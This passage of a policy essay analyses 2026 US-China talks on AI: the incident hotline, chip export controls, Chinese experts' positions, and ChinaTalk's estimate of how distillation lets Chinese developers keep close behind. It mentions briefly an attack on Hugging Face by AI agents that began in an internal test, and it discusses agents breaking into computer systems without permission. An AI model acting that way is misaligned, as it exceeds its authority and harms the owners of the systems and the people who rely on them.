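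Letting in evaluators and publishing perplexity figures are smaller sacrifices than a delay, but competitors can get some information from them about what a company is doing. An agreement would need much more disclosure of this kind.

Google has made no comparable sacrifice in public. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Anthropic's plan, says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google may still be willing to follow a rule that bound everyone. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman predicted, the day after his joint statement with Brockman, that AI progress would accelerate again in 2027. If Anthropic extends its delay in January while Google and OpenAI release stronger models, it will lose more ground, and concern for its reputation will be a less convincing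 explanation for the delay.

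## Whether the United States and China can agree on limits

American law cannot bind developers in China, so a limit on both countries would need an agreement between their governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other when something goes wrong, but they did not agree to slow its development.

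### What the two governments agreed

At the Beijing summit, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the meeting brought AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments. To Vima saw the agreement as a sign of how fiercely the two countries were competing.

The talks began in September, as part of trade negotiations in New York. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *商务部* (2026), said Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led the first conversation about AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of the results.

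By the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which The Straits Times quotes in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Trump and Xi decided to open a channel through which their governments could contact each other about AI incidents. They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said both sides had agreed to use that name. This is Trump's preferred term for AI, so the dialogue is not confined to systems far beyond human ability. The Chinese ministry kept writing "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *Urgent* (2026).

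Bessent told a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner on 10 November that the direct channel would let each government promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, urged the two countries to cooperate and manage their differences carefully, according to ifeng's *贝森特* (2026).

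The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry wrote only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

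Even the American version leaves open whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, President Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report from Taiwan, said the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November but gave no source. No account of such a meeting had appeared by early December. The two governments may have postponed it or counted the discussion in Shenzhen as the exchange.

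### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

Neither government has said who will staff the channel. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, 2026). Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but as economic officials they are unlikely to answer an emergency call about a runaway AI agent themselves.

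The governments have not defined "incident" either. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. Experts interviewed by VOA suggest different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a warning if an AI agent gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

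A low threshold would produce many warnings and expose more of what each side's developers are doing. A high one would protect secrets, but warnings might come too late. Triolo also points out that governments can't pass on incidents they don't know about, so each would first have to require its own companies to report them.

The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why a channel could be useful. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power grid, the United States would want to convince China quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But a government that had ordered one would also deny it, so a denial would help only if it came with evidence, such as the agents' logs. The logs could reveal how the developer's systems work, and Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects such information.

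The two countries' armed forces already have a more developed channel. Under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety, officers meet regularly and review rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). These talks have defined participants and written rules, which the AI channel still lacks. But China cancelled them in August 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel could also close during a crisis, when the two governments would need it most.

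### Chips, spies and a refusal to slow down

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the American government announced new limits on China's access to computing power. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent those chips in other countries. Data centres now need an American licence to rent them to Chinese companies, according to HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026). Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need special permission, unless the buyer is American.

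China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But China's published account of the summit left out the chip restrictions. Within a week of returning home, Trump proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to double it if trade talks failed.

American officials are also pursuing suspected smuggling and theft. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist, according to a headline in the Chinese magazine Caixin. The US Treasury has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the sanctions have no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in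 November in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, but returned with Trump's support. The affair gave members of Congress who want tighter controls another argument for them.

Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [super intelligence]", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports. Opposing "anything to control or stifle SI" would rule out a binding slowdown even if American officials wrote and enforced it. After he returned to Washington, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to introduce certain safety measures together, according to the Russian newspaper AiF. That agreement is consistent with his opposition to controls only if the measures don't restrict how fast companies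 develop AI.

### What Chinese officials and scholars want

Chinese officials present the American position as contradictory. A week before the summit, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), criticized the United States for calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports to China. It recommended putting cooperation first, keeping competition within limits, and not dividing the world into technological camps. A few days later, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

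Prominent Chinese experts don't want a slowdown either. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum in Hong Kong in early December where several of them discussed Amodei's and Altman's latest proposals. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, put development first. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, distrusted calls for restraint from powerful people with interests of their own.

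Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, thought AI had already begun to help improve itself. He and the others took the dangers seriously and supported working with the United States on safety. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and mandatory incident reporting have not stopped the industry from developing. His proposal would provide the domestic reporting that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs.

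Neither government has publicly said that it would prefer mutual restraint, which is a problem for the view that the two are in a stag hunt and lack only trust. China has an obvious reason not to want a freeze, which would leave it behind the United States. But these experts do not speak for Xi, and a government might reject a slowdown in public while remaining open to one on better terms.

### What would happen if only the United States slowed down

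ChinaTalk disputes an assumption often made by both Trump's critics and his supporters, that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would continue at the same speed and overtake them. Its reason is that Chinese developers make some of their progress by following American ones. It calls this "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind.

Chinese developers benefit from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. They also benefit from research techniques that American companies have already shown to work, and from training materials that become cheaper after a few months. Some may gain from stolen secrets.

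ChinaTalk builds its estimate in three steps:

1. Epoch AI compares the dates on which companies released their models and finds that Chinese ones have trailed by about seven months on average.
2. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months.
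3. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. This leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

The two methods agree, which is encouraging, but IFP had little evidence for estimating the effect of distillation and relied partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth slightly more than 6.5 months. It also thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because American companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

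ChinaTalk then considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the United States restricts the inputs to AI development, for example by limiting computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose much of its lead this way but probably not all of it, because each advance in capability takes several times more computing power than the last.

A rough calculation shows why. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so a 13-month lead amounts to 3.25 months per doubling. If American companies gave up half their computing power for good, they would lose one doubling. The remaining lead depends on what happens to drafting:

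| Computing power given up | Lead in months without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting still recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Half | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

The middle assumption is probably closer to the truth than the last, because a developer that has almost caught up has less to copy. Export controls could make up some of the loss. HK01 cites another IFP estimate that American chips will still supply about 65 per cent of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027, nearly half of it rented abroad. If the November rule cut Chinese developers' computing power by 30 per cent, the American lead without drafting would grow by about 1.7 months, roughly half the lead the United States would lose by halving its own computing power.

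In the other scenario, American companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing their models. Suppose Chinese models are nine months behind the best American models and seven months behind the best released ones. American companies then hold each model back for six more months. If the delay sets Chinese developers back six months, they fall 15 months behind the best American models and stay seven months behind the best released ones. If it sets them back only three months, they fall 12 months behind the best American models but are only four months behind the best released ones, so customers would see China catching up even though the American lead had grown.

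Delaying releases would give companies more time to test but would not slow the growth of AI capability. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test.

### Where the estimate is weakest

The American lead over China varies widely between skills. In ChinaTalk's view, it is smallest in agentic coding, where an AI system writes and tests software on its own. Chinese developers also seem to have relied most on distillation, or training on American models' outputs, for this skill. Anthropic reported in February that about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it had traced to Chinese distillers came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding. The American lead may therefore be smallest in the skill that matters most, since coding agents can help to build better AI and break into computers.

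American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the defences keep working, the American lead could grow towards 13 months, which would leave more time for safety. But Chinese developers would then depend less on American releases, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold, because resellers offer access through other countries and distillers can still see what a coding agent does even when its reasoning is hidden.

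ChinaTalk's argument is stronger for a short or mild slowdown than for a long one. The calculation for computing power describes one permanent cut, after which both sides advance at similar speeds. If American companies instead advanced at half the Chinese speed, a 6.5-month lead would disappear in 13 months, or somewhat later if drafting faded as the gap closed. That is a serious risk if the United States stops using AI to speed up research and China does not.

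Even so, the estimate weakens the assumption, common in race models, that a side gets nothing if it holds back alone. With that payoff at 0, as in the table at the start, the United States would need to be two-thirds sure that China would hold back before doing so itself. It would need to be only half sure if the payoff were 1, and one-third sure if it were 1.5. At 2, it would lose nothing by holding back even if China were certain to race. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without necessarily waiting for an agreement.

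But an American slowdown might do little to bring about an agreement. The United States could risk one partly because export controls hold China back, and Beijing sees those controls as an attempt to suppress its AI industry. Chinese officials could see American restraint combined with tighter controls as containment, much as the experts Qi quotes already do.

### A first step or the limit

The record of 2026 fits the commitment problem best. If that explanation is right, the two countries should agree where neither gains by breaking its word, as with the incident channel. A government whose AI has caused an accident usually wants its rival to know that it was an accident. But either side might gain by cheating on a limit on training, and neither has proposed a way to check compliance.

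Distrust would also explain small, low-risk steps like these. But Trump rejected limits in advance, while a government that wanted mutual restraint and doubted only its rival would have had reason to ask what the rival would accept in return. The best defence of the distrust explanation is that neither government yet thinks the danger is large enough to make restraint worthwhile, and that a worse accident could change that.

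Mearsheimer's theory easily explains the November chip rule, since a state that is ahead tries to stay ahead, however its leaders and its rival's feel about each other. Schmitt would have expected each government to reserve the power to decide what counts as an incident, and so far both have. But his account also allows enemies to follow rules of this kind, so the channel is not evidence against it.

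Girard would have expected each hostile act to provoke another. The chip rule and China's threat of countermeasures partly fit this pattern. China has also issued decrees that the US government says would punish companies for obeying American law. The Chinese commerce ministry calls them defensive. Yet the two governments have so far limited the escalation. They extended a trade truce to January 2027, and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up a plan for a stable relationship.

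Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it is reluctant to accept limits. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Past talks between rivals give reasons for both hope and doubt about the channel. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972. The American and Chinese navies have discussed safety at sea since 1998, with interruptions, and China's navy has grown much larger in that time.

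The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next the steps developers must take before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods could be a step toward that discussion. If both countries also required companies to report incidents, each government would gain knowledge about its own developers that it would need to enforce any limit.

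Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University quoted in The Straits Times, judges such summits by whether they produce working arrangements that don't need a president to settle every dispute. Such an arrangement for the AI channel would mean naming the people at each end and agreeing on which incidents they must report.
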